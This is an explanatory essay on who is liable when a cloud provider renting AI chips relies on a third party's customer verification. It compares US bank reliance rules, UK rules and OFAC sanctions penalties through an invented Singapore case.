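# Who is liable when a cloud provider relies on someone else's customer verification

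## What a cloud provider must find out about a customer, and who else can find it out

A cloud provider rents out computers that it keeps in its own buildings. In the most basic service, called infrastructure as a service, the customer gets processing power, storage and networking over the internet and decides what software to run, while the provider maintains the machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a rule on checking foreign cloud customers in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposed rule defines the service broadly, including part of a shared machine, a whole server reserved for one customer, and free trials.

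Governments first wanted to know who rents cloud servers because of hacking. An attacker can rent a server under a false name, steal data through it and move to another server before investigators can get a court order for the records. If the attacker rents through a foreign reseller that keeps no records, the name may not be recorded anywhere.

The second reason was artificial intelligence (AI). Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips working together, and the United States restricts exports of the best chips to China because such models could help with weapons design, espionage and cyberattacks. In 2009 and again in 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security took the position that providing computing power remotely fell outside export controls, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).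 A company that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them in a third country. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted this in November 2026 by requiring a license for chips that will give large amounts of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or certain other countries.

Much therefore depends on what the provider knows. Customs officers can inspect a crate of chips, but when chips are rented across a border, only data crosses it. The practical ways to stop such a rental are for the provider to refuse the customer at sign-up or cut off access later.

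### Four facts about a customer

A provider that wants to "know its customer" must establish at least four things, and a customer can pass three of these checks and fail the fourth.

The most basic thing a provider must find out is whether the customer is who it says it is. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses it connects from. The provider would then check documents or other evidence until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. The written procedures for doing this are called a customer identification program. Companies that commented on an earlier draft told the Bureau that providers had no uniform practice, though most asked for an email address and a payment method. Identity checks fail through forgery and impersonation, for instance when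 somebody signs up with the registration number of a real company they have no connection to. Some commenters doubted that the checks were worthwhile, because capable attackers know how to get past them. Even a perfect identity check may reveal very little, since a shell company usually is the company it says it is.

The provider must also identify the customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to count anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the ownership interests or who exercises "substantial control". The evidence is in share registers, trust deeds and private contracts, most of which only the customer and its owners hold. Owners can also avoid the percentage test by splitting their shares. If five associates hold 20 percent each, none reaches the threshold, and whether any of them counts depends on the meaning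 of "substantial control", on which the Bureau asked for public comment. Another common way to conceal ownership is to use a nominee, who is named as the shareholder but holds the shares for someone else.

A customer's ultimate parent is the company at the top of its chain of ownership, and what matters is where that company has its headquarters. The ultimate parent is not the same as a beneficial owner. A big Chinese listed company may have no shareholder with close to 25 percent, so its Singapore subsidiary has no beneficial owner by shareholding, even though its ultimate parent is in China. A Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore and owns one company there is a Chinese beneficial owner of a company with no Chinese parent. The minimum list of information in the 2024 proposal includes the names of beneficial owners but not the ultimate parent. Under the November 2026 rule, whether a rental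 needs a license depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a provider that collected everything on the 2024 list could still lack the information it needs.

To find a customer's ultimate parent company, somebody has to trace each owner in turn, often through the company registers of several countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out access to Nvidia's chips, shows the limits of what an outsider can learn from clean filings. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), Megaspeed is wholly owned by Swiftdata, another Singapore company, and the only officers on file at either firm are two Singapore citizens. But being an officer doesn't make someone an owner, so an outsider still has to find out who owns Swiftdata. The US suspects Megaspeed of having helped Beijing get access to chips whose export to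 China it restricts. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company says it cooperated, and that it has hired an American law firm to count its chips and verify its compliance. Investigations in Singapore and the US were still open in late November, as Liang reported in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026).

The same filings do show that Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from zero to $294 million. Such growth doesn't prove wrongdoing, especially during a boom in AI chips, but it is a red flag, meaning a sign that should make a reasonable firm doubt what a customer has told it and look further. An obvious question to ask would be where the money came from.

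The last fact is whether the customer is on a sanctions list or a trade blacklist. Sanctions lists name people and firms that others may not do business with. The US Entity List, a trade blacklist, names firms that may not acquire AI chips and other sensitive technology without a US license. This is the easiest of the four facts to look up, because the government that imposes the ban also publishes the names. Searches still go wrong because of spelling, transliteration and timing, and they miss unlisted affiliates of listed firms. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a rule to extend some of its listings to such affiliates, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule on hold until January 10, 2027. For now, a company can pass a list search even if its owner is listed.

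### Who can supply the answers

The easiest source to consult is the customer, who is most likely to know the truth but also has the most reason to hide it if it is awkward. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide, says signed customer statements are still necessary but warns that boilerplate cannot by itself outweigh other signs of a violation. The official red flags it lists include a customer refusing to disclose where its ultimate parent is or giving an incomplete answer.

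A provider can also hire an agent, such as an outsourcing firm that collects and inspects documents. This saves labor, but the agent usually sees the same papers the provider would have seen. Another regulated firm, such as the customer's bank, may know more. The bank had its own legal duty to identify the customer and may have watched the customer's payments for years. Banking law has detailed rules on when one firm may rely on another's customer verification. But the bank had to establish different facts, so its file may cover the people behind the account very well and still omit where a parent company has its headquarters.

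An accredited verifier is a private firm approved under an official scheme to check identity or ownership for others. Such specialists should be better than a cloud firm's sales department at tracing a chain of companies. Many providers can rely on the same certificate, so a mistake in it can affect many of them. Finally, registries are records that governments keep or run, such as company registers. They have the authority of the state behind them, but many company registers largely record what companies file, so any one entry may have had little checking.

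Two of these sources can agree and still amount to one piece of evidence. If the customer filled in the register's form and the verifier copied the owner's name from the register, both sources repeat the customer's own statement, even though they look more official.

A source's answer can be wrong for one of three reasons. Someone may have deceived the source, for example with a forged share register that a competent examiner would also have accepted. The source may have been careless, for example by confusing two companies with similar names. Or the answer may have been correct when the source gave it but is now out of date.

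One of these errors, staleness, has already affected a data center. DayOne, a Singapore operator, leased 18 megawatts of capacity to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. On November 23, 2026, the US added Megaspeed and six related firms to the Entity List. Speedmatrix was among them, and DayOne is now moving to end the contract, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. DayOne could not have found Speedmatrix on the list before signing. A landlord can also look for other warning signs, and Singapore's police had said in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed. The 2024 proposal tried to deal with staleness by having providers re-check customers' information periodically and having customers report new beneficial owners.

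A register that records legal shareholders may correctly name a local shareholder who holds the shares for somebody abroad. If a provider treats that entry as proof of who ultimately controls the company, the mistake is the provider's rather than the source's.

### Reliance, delegation and fault

The government can impose on a provider both a duty to find out who its customers are and a ban on supplying certain customers. A provider can carry out every check the duty requires and still break the ban, so an excuse for breaching one does not automatically excuse breaching the other.

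A bar at a music festival is in much the same position as a cloud provider. It must check ages and must not serve minors, but it has no time to study everyone's passport. Suppose the festival's gate staff check passports and give each adult a wristband. If the law lets the bar treat the wristband as its own age check, that is *reliance*, meaning that another party's check satisfies the bar's legal duty. If the bar instead pays a doorman to check passports on its behalf, that is *delegation*, and the bar is responsible for the doorman's mistakes as if the bartender had made them.

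The gate staff mistakenly give a sixteen-year-old a wristband, and the bar serves him. Under *permissive reliance*, the bar was allowed to skip checking his passport but must still pay the fine for serving him. Under *protective reliance*, it pays no fine if it met the law's conditions, which might be that the wristband was intact and the boy did not look like a child.

How much the bar needs that protection depends on the standard of fault. Under *strict liability*, a party is liable for a breach even if it didn't know of the breach and wasn't careless. Speeding is often treated this way, so a driver with a broken speedometer still gets a ticket. Under a *knowledge standard*, a party is liable only if it knew a fact or was aware that the fact was highly likely to be true. For example, someone who innocently buys a stolen bicycle is not liable, but a buyer who pays a tenth of the normal price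 in a parking lot and deliberately asks no questions probably is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of knowledge also covers such cases, because it allows awareness to be inferred from a person's willful avoidance of facts.

A *safe harbor* protects a party from liability if it has taken specified steps. For example, an American taxpayer whose installments add up to at least last year's tax bill generally escapes the penalty for underpayment, even if she owes much more this year. Protective reliance is a safe harbor in which the specified steps include using someone else's verification.

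US export law uses both standards of fault. According to Morgan Lewis, unlicensed export transactions with a firm on the Entity List fall under strict liability, whereas several of the controls based on an item's user and intended use require knowledge. In the same rental, an honest mistake about whether a customer is on the list may therefore have quite different consequences for the provider than an honest mistake about the customer's parent company.

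### The Singapore case

In an invented case, a US-owned provider rents 1,000 advanced chips at its data center in Malaysia to a company in Singapore. Before signing, the provider looks the customer up in the company register, which shows a local owner. It also buys a report from an accredited verifier, which names the same owner. Neither the customer nor the owner is on any list. The provider opens the account in good faith. Months later, it learns that the customer's ultimate parent is in China.

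A thousand of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip, exceed the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives that threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Each H100 scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold.

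The places are realistic too. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists Malaysia and Singapore among five countries with a higher than normal risk that chips end up with the wrong user. AsiaOne describes how Chinese firms set up in Singapore to reduce their exposure to tension between China and the US, a practice nicknamed "Singapore-washing". This is not unlawful in itself, so a Singapore address is not enough for the provider to clear a customer or rule it out.

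The provider could have ended up with the wrong answer in different ways. The local owner may be a nominee who holds the shares for the Chinese parent under a private agreement that the customer hid from everyone. The agreement may instead have been among the papers the customer sent to the verifier, but nobody there read it. Or the local owner may have been genuine on the day of the check and sold the company to the Chinese parent six weeks later. In each case, the provider did the same things and has the same two documents in its file.

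Each party could arguably be held liable. The provider chose the customer, collected the rent and could have switched the chips off. The verifier was paid for an answer that was wrong, at least in the first two versions. The registry published an entry that the state invites people to rely on. The customer is the obvious wrongdoer if it lied, but its assets may be out of reach, and in the third version it may not have lied at all. If everyone did what the law required, arguably nobody should pay. The public would then bear the harm, because no fine can take back computing power that the parent has already used.

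## Bank rules on relying on another firm's customer identification

US regulators answered a version of this question for banks in 2003. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 had required the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying people who open accounts at financial institutions. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the main US law against money laundering, wrote the rule for banks with the banking regulators. They explained their choices in the preamble to FinCEN's *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions* (2003). A bank must have a written customer identification program that meets the same "reasonable belief" standard the 2024 proposal sets for cloud providers.

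The regulators' July 2002 draft had no clause allowing a bank to rely on another firm's identity checks. Many of the roughly 500 comments asked for one. Without it, if a customer had a credit card from one company in a banking group, a mortgage from a second and a brokerage account with a third, all three would have to check her identity. The regulators accepted that a bank should sometimes be able to rely on another institution's identity check, and the final rule allows this on four conditions.

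### The four conditions

The conditions are in 31 CFR 1020.220(a)(6). The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, has the wording in force in July 2026 under *Customer identification program requirements for banks*.

First, the customer must have, or be opening, an account or similar relationship with the other institution, which gives that institution its own reason to know who she is. A firm whose only dealing with her was to check her passport for the bank does not qualify.

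The bank's reliance must also be reasonable under the circumstances. The rule doesn't define this, but the regulators' staff gave an example in FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements* of January 2004. In the example, another institution checked a longstanding customer's identity years ago, before any rule required it. A bank may use that check if it can show that doing so is reasonable, for instance by reviewing the procedures the institution followed at the time. A bank that ignored an obvious warning about the customer or the other institution would presumably fail this condition.

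The third condition is that the other institution must have its own legal duty to run an anti-money-laundering program and a federal regulator, meaning one of the federal banking agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. An insurance company that only a state regulates does not qualify, however careful it is, and neither does the Singapore office of a Singapore bank.

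Finally, the other institution must sign a contract agreeing to certify every year that it has implemented its anti-money-laundering program and that it or its agent will carry out the tasks the bank has delegated. The contract gives the bank a standard way to show examiners what each institution was supposed to do.

The 2004 guidance lists the tasks a bank can pass on to another institution: checking identity, keeping records, comparing customers with any terrorist lists designated for the purpose, and telling customers why the bank wants their information. The other institution does not have to use the same procedures as the bank. Relying on another institution does not satisfy the bank's separate duty to screen for sanctions.

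### Who answers when the other institution fails

Suppose a woman with a brokerage account opens a checking account at a bank, which relies on the broker's identity check. The broker's clerk never looked at her passport, and she turns out to be using a stolen name. This is protective reliance, because under the 2003 preamble the bank is not responsible for the broker's failure if it can show that its reliance was reasonable and that it had obtained the contract and the certificates.

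The bank has the burden of proof. If any condition is not met, the bank "remains solely responsible" for applying its own program to the customer, according to FinCEN and the banking regulators. If a broker forgot to send this year's certificate, the bank would apparently have to defend itself as if it had never relied on the broker, even though the missing certificate had nothing to do with the clerk's mistake.

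The broker has its own duty to identify the woman, and its regulator can still penalize it for failing. The regulators also wrote that they expected to share information to find out whether institutions were meeting the conditions. But nothing in the preamble moves the bank's liability onto the broker. If the broker met all its own legal duties and only failed to do something extra it had promised the bank, any remedy the bank had would be under the contract.

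The protection is also less secure than it looks, because the release from liability appears only in the preamble. The clause in the regulation lists when a bank may rely on another firm but does not cover liability for mistakes. Anyone drafting a similar clause for cloud providers would do better to put the release in the rule itself.

Banks get no such protection when they delegate identity checks to an agent. When a car dealer or mortgage broker arranges a loan on a bank's behalf, the bank may have the agent check the borrower's identity, but the bank is ultimately responsible for whether the agent does it properly.

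The regulators noted this contrast without explaining it, but the conditions for reliance suggest a reason. The stockbroker has a legal duty to identify the customer and the car dealer does not, so if the regulators had excused the bank for the dealer's mistakes, nobody would have had a duty to identify the borrower correctly. Supervision alone does not seem to be enough, because the preamble also offers banks no protection for using outside contractors, even though regulators can examine the work those contractors do for most federally regulated banks. A contractor that identifies customers badly may breach its contract with the bank, but the identification rule does not apply to it.

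The same check can count as reliance or as delegation, depending on how the firms set it up, and a mistake has different consequences for the firm using the check in each case. In one example from the 2004 guidance, two banks offer a jointly branded credit card, which one bank issues while the other acts as its agent. If the second bank checks the applicants as an agent, the issuer is responsible for the agent's mistakes. If the applicants are also the second bank's customers and the two banks have the required contract and certificates, the issuer may rely on the second bank instead.

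The contract condition allows the relied-on institution to use an agent of its own, which leads to an odd result. A bank that hires an outsourcing firm to check passports is responsible for the firm's mistakes, but apparently not if it relies on a stockbroker that hires the same firm. This makes some sense if what matters is that a supervised firm with its own duty is responsible for the check, since the broker is still responsible for its agent's mistakes.

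### What a bank may assume about a passport

Every identity check ultimately relies on some document or record that the checker cannot fully test. Once a bank has verified a customer using government-issued identification, such as a passport or driver's license, regulators do not require it to find out whether the government validly issued the document. But if the document shows obvious signs of fraud, the bank must consider them in deciding whether it can reasonably believe that it knows who the customer is.

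So a bank does not break the rule just by accepting a good forgery, but it may if it accepts a passport with a photograph peeling off the page. Most of those who commented on documents said that banks had no means of authenticating them. The regulators agreed that banks had no official source for checking a passport number or a taxpayer number, and wrote the rule accordingly. Some companies that sold verification technology urged the regulators to make banks authenticate documents automatically, but the final rule does not require it.

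The regulators did encourage banks to ask for more than one document and to use other methods, such as comparing the customer's details with a credit report or asking another bank for a reference. They cited the rise in identity theft as a reason. A bank has the strongest excuse for accepting a convincing forgery when it has no better way to check. If a government later offered a quick and cheap way to confirm a passport number, a bank that didn't use it would be harder to defend.

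Banks can rely less on private credentials than on government documents such as passports. The 2004 guidance allows a bank to use a digital certificate, an electronic credential from a third party, as one of its methods of verifying a customer who signs up over the internet. But the bank is responsible for ensuring that the third party authenticates people as carefully as the bank itself would. An accredited verifier's report on a cloud customer is more like a digital certificate than a passport. By analogy, a cloud provider would have to know how the verifier works before it could safely use the report.

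Documents also reveal less about companies than about people. For a company, the rule suggests documents that show it exists, such as certified articles of incorporation or a government-issued business license. Even when genuine, these generally don't show who ultimately owns the company.

### The customer's word about its owners

Until May 2018, US banks had no general duty to find out who owned the companies that opened accounts with them. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) created that duty. Under the current text, 31 CFR 1010.230 (eCFR, *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*), a bank must identify everyone who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of a company customer, and one person who runs it, such as the chief executive.

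The person who opens the account supplies the names of the company's owners and certifies that they are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The bank must then verify those people's identities, but it does not have to verify that they own the company. For example, if a company names a Mr. Tan as its only owner and sends a copy of his passport, the bank must check the passport but may rely on the company's statement that he holds the shares.

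The bank may accept the customer's answer unless it knows facts that would reasonably call that answer into question. What the bank knew is judged as a sensible bank would have understood it, so a bank that knew about Mr. Tan's agreement to hold the shares for somebody else cannot defend itself by saying that it saw nothing odd in it. A fact that the bank never learned does not count against it under this test. That could reward banks for not looking, although they also have a duty to monitor customers and update their information according to the risk.

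FinCEN defended this leniency by arguing that the customer is generally the best source of information about its owners, and generally the only one banks had. It expected that banks could accept the customer's answer in the "overwhelming majority" of cases. It also recognized that the person signing might not know about interests held through other companies or through agreements with nominal owners, which is how ownership is hidden in one version of the Singapore case. Some commenters wanted a notary or the company's board to approve the form, but FinCEN refused because this would delay opening accounts without a matching benefit.

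FinCEN gave banks less protection than they asked for. Several commenters wanted a full safe harbor, under which any bank that collected the official form would have met the ownership requirement. They pointed to an existing safe harbor for a form that foreign banks sign. FinCEN answered that the foreign banks' form requires more. The foreign bank's official must certify that the contents are true and correct, while a company's representative certifies only to the best of his knowledge. The foreign bank also promises not to serve shell banks and appoints somebody in the United States to receive legal papers. FinCEN added that there are far fewer foreign banks with US accounts than there are companies. These reasons suggest that before a regulator might let a cloud provider rely completely on a customer's signed statement, the statement would have to include, for example, an unqualified statement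 of fact and name a person within reach of the courts.

A bank may also rely on another institution for the ownership check, on the same conditions as for the identity check. This may add very little, because the other institution was also allowed to take the customer's word.

FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), an order of February 13, reduced how often a bank must check who owns a company. Previously, a bank had in principle to identify and verify a company's owners each time the company opened another account, though FinCEN had already allowed some shortcuts. Now a bank may limit the checks to the company's first account, to times when the bank knows facts that cast doubt on the earlier answer, and to times when its own risk procedures call for a new check. In the last case, the customer can confirm by telephone that nothing has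 changed, as long as the bank keeps a record of the call.

Banks had complained that the repeated checks cost a lot and achieved little, and many of the checks probably did turn up the same names. But a check at each new account could also reveal an unreported sale of the company. On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed to write the February relief into the rule itself. The proposal's two other main changes concern questions about immigration status and work authorization, and which taxpayer numbers banks may accept, as WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) explains. None of the three changes would alter who is liable when one institution relies on another. The proposal is open for comment until January 19, 2027.

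### Twenty years of temporary permission

Stockbrokers have a similar identification rule. Many of their customers come through investment advisers, who may know the customers much better than the broker does. Advisers registered with the SEC have a federal regulator, but when the identification rules took effect, the Treasury had proposed and not yet finalized a rule requiring advisers to run anti-money-laundering programs. Brokers were therefore not technically allowed to rely on advisers, as the trade association SIFMA (2013) recalled in a letter to the SEC.

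In February 2004, after consulting FinCEN, SEC staff wrote in a letter that they would not recommend enforcement action against a broker for treating a registered adviser as if it were already subject to an anti-money-laundering program rule. According to a later staff letter, SEC (2024), this permission was to end no later than when such a rule for advisers took effect.

The SEC staff letter of December 3, 2025, *No-Action Relief Under Broker-Dealer Customer Identification Program Rule*, extends the permission for brokers to rely on advisers and covers the beneficial ownership requirements as well as the identity check. The extension runs to January 1, 2028, according to the law firm Katten's *SEC Extends Relief Allowing Brokers to Rely on Advisers for AML Compliance*. By then, the temporary arrangement will have lasted nearly 24 years. A rule that puts the duty on advisers now exists, but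 their compliance deadline has been postponed.

The letters protect brokers less than a regulation would, because they are only statements of what SEC staff will recommend and don't change the rule. But they show that regulators will sometimes waive part of the third condition when the relied-on firms are already supervised and a rule for them is coming. Advisers could get this treatment because the SEC already registered them and had the power to examine them.

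### Reliance that leaves the firm liable

The usual international approach is to let a financial institution rely on another firm's customer checks. Under Recommendation 17 of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, countries may allow this, but ultimate responsibility stays with the institution that relies on the checks. Under regulation 39 of the United Kingdom's Money Laundering Regulations 2017, a firm may use another firm's customer checks but remains liable for any failure to carry them out. The European Union's 2015 directive on money laundering takes the same approach.

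The British conditions mostly concern access to evidence. A relying firm must immediately obtain the information about the customer from the other firm and arrange to get copies of the underlying documents as soon as it asks for them. In the American clause, the contract covers who will perform the checks, and the clause does not expressly require the bank to receive copies. This fits the difference in liability, since a British firm must answer for the check and so needs to be able to see what it was based on.

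British firms also have a wider choice of whom to rely on. The other firm can be abroad, as long as it is subject to equivalent requirements and is supervised for compliance with them. A London bank can in principle rely on a supervised bank in Singapore, whereas the American clause covers only firms with a US federal regulator. But Britain gives firms no protection from the other firm's mistakes, while the United States strongly protects those that rely on the smaller group its clause covers.

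Whether an arrangement counts as reliance or delegation also matters much less in Britain than in the American car dealer and credit card examples. A British firm that hires an agent or an outsourcing company to check customers remains liable for failures, just as it does when it relies on another regulated firm.

Under the British rule, the relying firm "remains liable" only for a failure to carry out the required checks. These checks are largely a matter of taking reasonable measures, so if the other firm took them and a skilled forger still deceived it, there may be no failure. The American rule also judges a bank by its procedures and its reasonable belief. The two models therefore differ most when the other firm was careless. If the other firm was careful but still misidentified the customer, the relying firm has a good defense under either model to the charge that it failed to check.

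Permissive reliance gives a firm less reason to rely on others. The firm avoids asking the customer for the same documents again, but it takes on the risk of mistakes by people it does not manage. That may be worthwhile for a small account, but if a customer wants to rent a thousand chips, a cautious firm would probably recheck the documents itself, and relying on the other firm would then save it very little work.

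### The Singapore case under both models

Neither the American nor the British bank rules apply when a cloud provider rents out chips. To see how the Singapore case would come out if they did, we can treat the accredited verifier as the institution the provider relied on and assume for now that it met every condition.

If the local owner is a nominee under an agreement that the customer hid from everyone, the provider would probably have a defense under both models, because the verifier took reasonable steps and the customer deceived it. A US bank, however, must get the owners' names from the person who opens the account, along with that person's certification that they are accurate. The provider in this case has only a register entry and a report. In 2016, FinCEN refused to let banks rely solely on ownership information they had already gathered from other sources, because it wanted a current,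 certified statement. Unless the verifier had obtained such a statement, a bank that did only what the provider did would have skipped a required step, even though it had arguably looked harder for the owner than the rule demands.

The American and British models give different results when the customer sent the agreement to the verifier with other papers and nobody at the verifier read it. The provider is excused for the verifier's carelessness under the American model if all four conditions are met, but is liable for it under the British model.

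If one of the American conditions was missing, the provider would have to defend its own work, and the dispute would be about what the provider knew. The nominee agreement casts doubt on the owner's name, but it was in the verifier's file and no one had read it. The ownership rule has no provision on whether a firm "has knowledge" of a page it holds but hasn't read, let alone a page its contractor holds. The government would have a better argument if the verifier was the provider's agent, since a firm is responsible for what its agent does in carrying out the check.

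In the last version, the owner sold the company after the check, so there was no failure at sign-up for reliance to excuse. The provider's liability depends on whether it should have noticed the sale. Both systems make the firm that has the account mainly responsible for noticing such changes. The British and international rules let a firm rely on others for the initial checks but not for the continuing monitoring of the customer. Under the February 2026 order, a US bank must check the owners again if it learns of facts that cast doubt on the old answer, or if its risk procedures require it. So under either system, a provider that saw the customer's bills suddenly start going to a Chinese company's address would have to ask about it. A provider that saw nothing unusual would have a good defense, even if the Chinese parent had been using the chips for months.

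Under either model, an excuse would cover only the duty to check, not the ban on supplying the customer.

The verifier also fell far short of meeting every American condition. The table applies the conditions to the sources a provider might use for the Singapore customer. It leaves out reasonableness, which depends on the facts of each case.

| Source | Shares the customer? | Has its own anti-money-laundering duty and a US federal regulator? | Could give the annual certificate? |
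|---|---|---|---|
| A US bank where the customer has an account | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it agreed to |
| A bank in Singapore | Yes | No, its supervisor is in Singapore | It could certify only a program under Singapore law |
| An accredited verifier that the provider hires | Usually not | No | It has no required program to certify |
| A company register | No, it only records the company | No | No |

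If the provider hires the verifier, the verifier has no relationship of its own with the customer and looks much like the car dealer who checks a borrower for a bank. If the customer hires the verifier and shows the certificate to several providers, the verifier has a relationship with the customer but depends for its fees on the company it is supposed to check. In either case, no regulator supervises the verifier for this work as regulators supervise banks. A provider could readily write a contract requiring annual certificates, but a contract could not give the verifier a public duty to identify cloud customers or a regulator to enforce that duty. The SEC's solution for advisers doesn't transfer easily either, because advisers already had a federal regulator.

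The US bank comes closest to qualifying, but it has little to gain from signing. It would have to make promises every year to a cloud company about a customer it has already checked for its own purposes. Its file may also omit the parent company, because the US ownership rule excludes certain entities, including companies whose shares are registered with the SEC. If such a company owns a quarter or more of a bank's customer, the bank does not have to name any person behind that stake. If the Singapore customer is a subsidiary of a Chinese company listed in New York, the bank's ownership form could be complete and correct while naming only one manager in Singapore and not mentioning China.

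In 2016 a commenter urged FinCEN to require the Legal Entity Identifier, a worldwide code for companies that take part in financial transactions. FinCEN declined, partly because the bodies that issue the codes used an ownership threshold of 50 percent, did not require the owner to be a human being and did not verify the identities of beneficial owners. The first two are serious drawbacks for a bank trying to identify a person. They would matter less to a cloud provider looking for a parent company, but the provider would still need someone to have verified the parent's identity.

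## Strict liability in sanctions law and what reliance counts for there

A US bank's defense for relying on a stockbroker's identity check does not cover sanctions. If the customer turns out to be on a US sanctions list, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers US financial sanctions, can penalize the bank even if nobody there knew who the customer was.

### Liability without knowledge

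OFAC's main list is the list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, or SDN List. US persons must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed person or company, and must stop doing business with them. "US persons" means US citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A US company's foreign subsidiary often isn't a US person, but that may not help a technology company, because a service that comes from American servers or staff can count as an export from the United States, whichever subsidiary signed the contract. The SDN List is separate from the Commerce Department's Entity List, which includes Megaspeed, and a company can be on one without being on the other.

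Most of these sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Under a typical set of IEEPA regulations, republished on the website CustomsMobile, only willful violators face prison, for up to 20 years. Civil penalties don't require willfulness, so a provider that rents chips to a sanctioned company is liable even if it screened the customer, asked sensible questions and believed the answers. A few prohibitions are narrower, such as the ban on sending goods to a third country for onward shipment to Iran, which applies only to exporters who knew or had reason to know where the goods were going.

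### Companies that are not on any list

OFAC uses the word "blocked" for anyone whose property US persons must freeze. Under its 50 Percent Rule, a company is also blocked if blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it, even if the company is on no list. Since 2014 OFAC has added together the stakes of different blocked persons. If three sanctioned brothers each own 20 percent of a company, the company is blocked because their stakes total 60 percent, although none of them reaches the 25 percent threshold for beneficial owners.

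Indirect ownership counts too, and OFAC applies the rule to each company in the chain in turn. If a sanctioned firm owns half of a holding company, the holding company is blocked. If the holding company owns half of a cloud customer, the customer is also blocked, even though the sanctioned firm's economic share in it is only a quarter. But if the sanctioned firm owns 40 percent of the holding company, and the holding company owns all of the customer, the rule does not block the customer. The rule is based on ownership rather than control, so it does not block a company just because a sanctioned person runs it and owns 49 percent of it.

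OFAC does not publish a full list of the companies the rule covers, so firms must work out the ownership themselves or buy the answer from a data vendor. A firm can check the listed names a vendor supplies against the government's own list, but it has no official list for checking the vendor's ownership data.

### Where fault matters again

OFAC does not have to fine everyone who is liable. Its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2017), Appendix A to 31 CFR Part 501, allow it to close a case with no action or a cautionary letter, publish a finding of violation without a fine, impose a civil penalty, or refer the case for prosecution. OFAC chooses by weighing eleven "general factors". Several concern fault: whether the firm acted willfully or recklessly, whether it knew what was happening or should have known from readily available information, and whether it had a compliance program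 suited to its risks. OFAC also considers the harm to the sanctions program, the firm's size and experience, how the firm fixed the problem, and whether it cooperated.

Good-faith reliance on somebody else's check is not one of the eleven factors, so a provider has to argue it under one or more of them. A report from a competent verifier is some evidence that the provider was not reckless, and paying for it is part of a compliance program. But if the report discloses, even deep in the text, that the verifier did not check who was behind a family trust, OFAC could argue that the provider had reason to know the check was incomplete.

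OFAC sets a fine by starting from a base penalty, which depends on whether the case is "egregious", meaning particularly serious, and whether the firm reported the violation voluntarily. In deciding whether a case is egregious, OFAC gives the most weight to willfulness or recklessness and to what the firm knew. When it adopted the guidelines in 2009, OFAC explained that a firm that reports itself would get a base penalty at least 50 percent lower than in a similar case without a report.

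A report counts as voluntary only if OFAC receives it before or at the same time as OFAC or another government agency discovers the violation. A provider can lose this discount by bad luck, because its report no longer counts as voluntary if a bank has already stopped the customer's payment and reported it to OFAC, as banks must. A provider that relies on a verifier would therefore want a contract that requires the verifier to tell it about any mistake immediately.

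### A $4 million payment

Suppose that in the Singapore case the hidden Chinese parent is on the SDN List under an IEEPA program and wholly owns the customer. The customer has made a single payment of $4 million to the provider for the chips.

The maximum penalty is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. OFAC (2025) set the fixed sum at $377,700 in January 2025. Agencies normally raise such figures every year for inflation, but the White House budget office canceled the 2026 increase because a lapse in government funding had left the country without consumer price data for October 2025 (OMB, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). The 2025 figures therefore remain in use (Baker McKenzie, *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*). The maximum here is $8 million, twice the $4 million transaction value.

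In an egregious case, the base penalty can be as high as the maximum, or half the maximum if the provider reported itself. In a non-egregious case that the provider reported itself, OFAC starts from half the value of the transaction, which would be $2 million here, but caps the base penalty at half the fixed sum, or $188,850 per violation. Without a voluntary report, a non-egregious case starts from what OFAC's *Amendment of Applicable Schedule Amount* (2022) calls the "applicable schedule amount", which rises with the size of the transaction. The top amount, now $377,700, applies to payments of $200,000 or more.

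Cloud customers often pay monthly, and OFAC commonly counts each payment as a separate violation. The table therefore also shows the result if the customer pays the same $4 million in twelve installments of about $333,000.

| Type of case | One payment | Twelve payments |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, self-reported | $188,850 | $2,000,000 |
| Not egregious, not self-reported | $377,700 | $4,532,400 |
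| Egregious, self-reported | Up to $4,000,000 | Up to $4,000,000 |
| Egregious, not self-reported | Up to $8,000,000 | Up to $8,000,000 |

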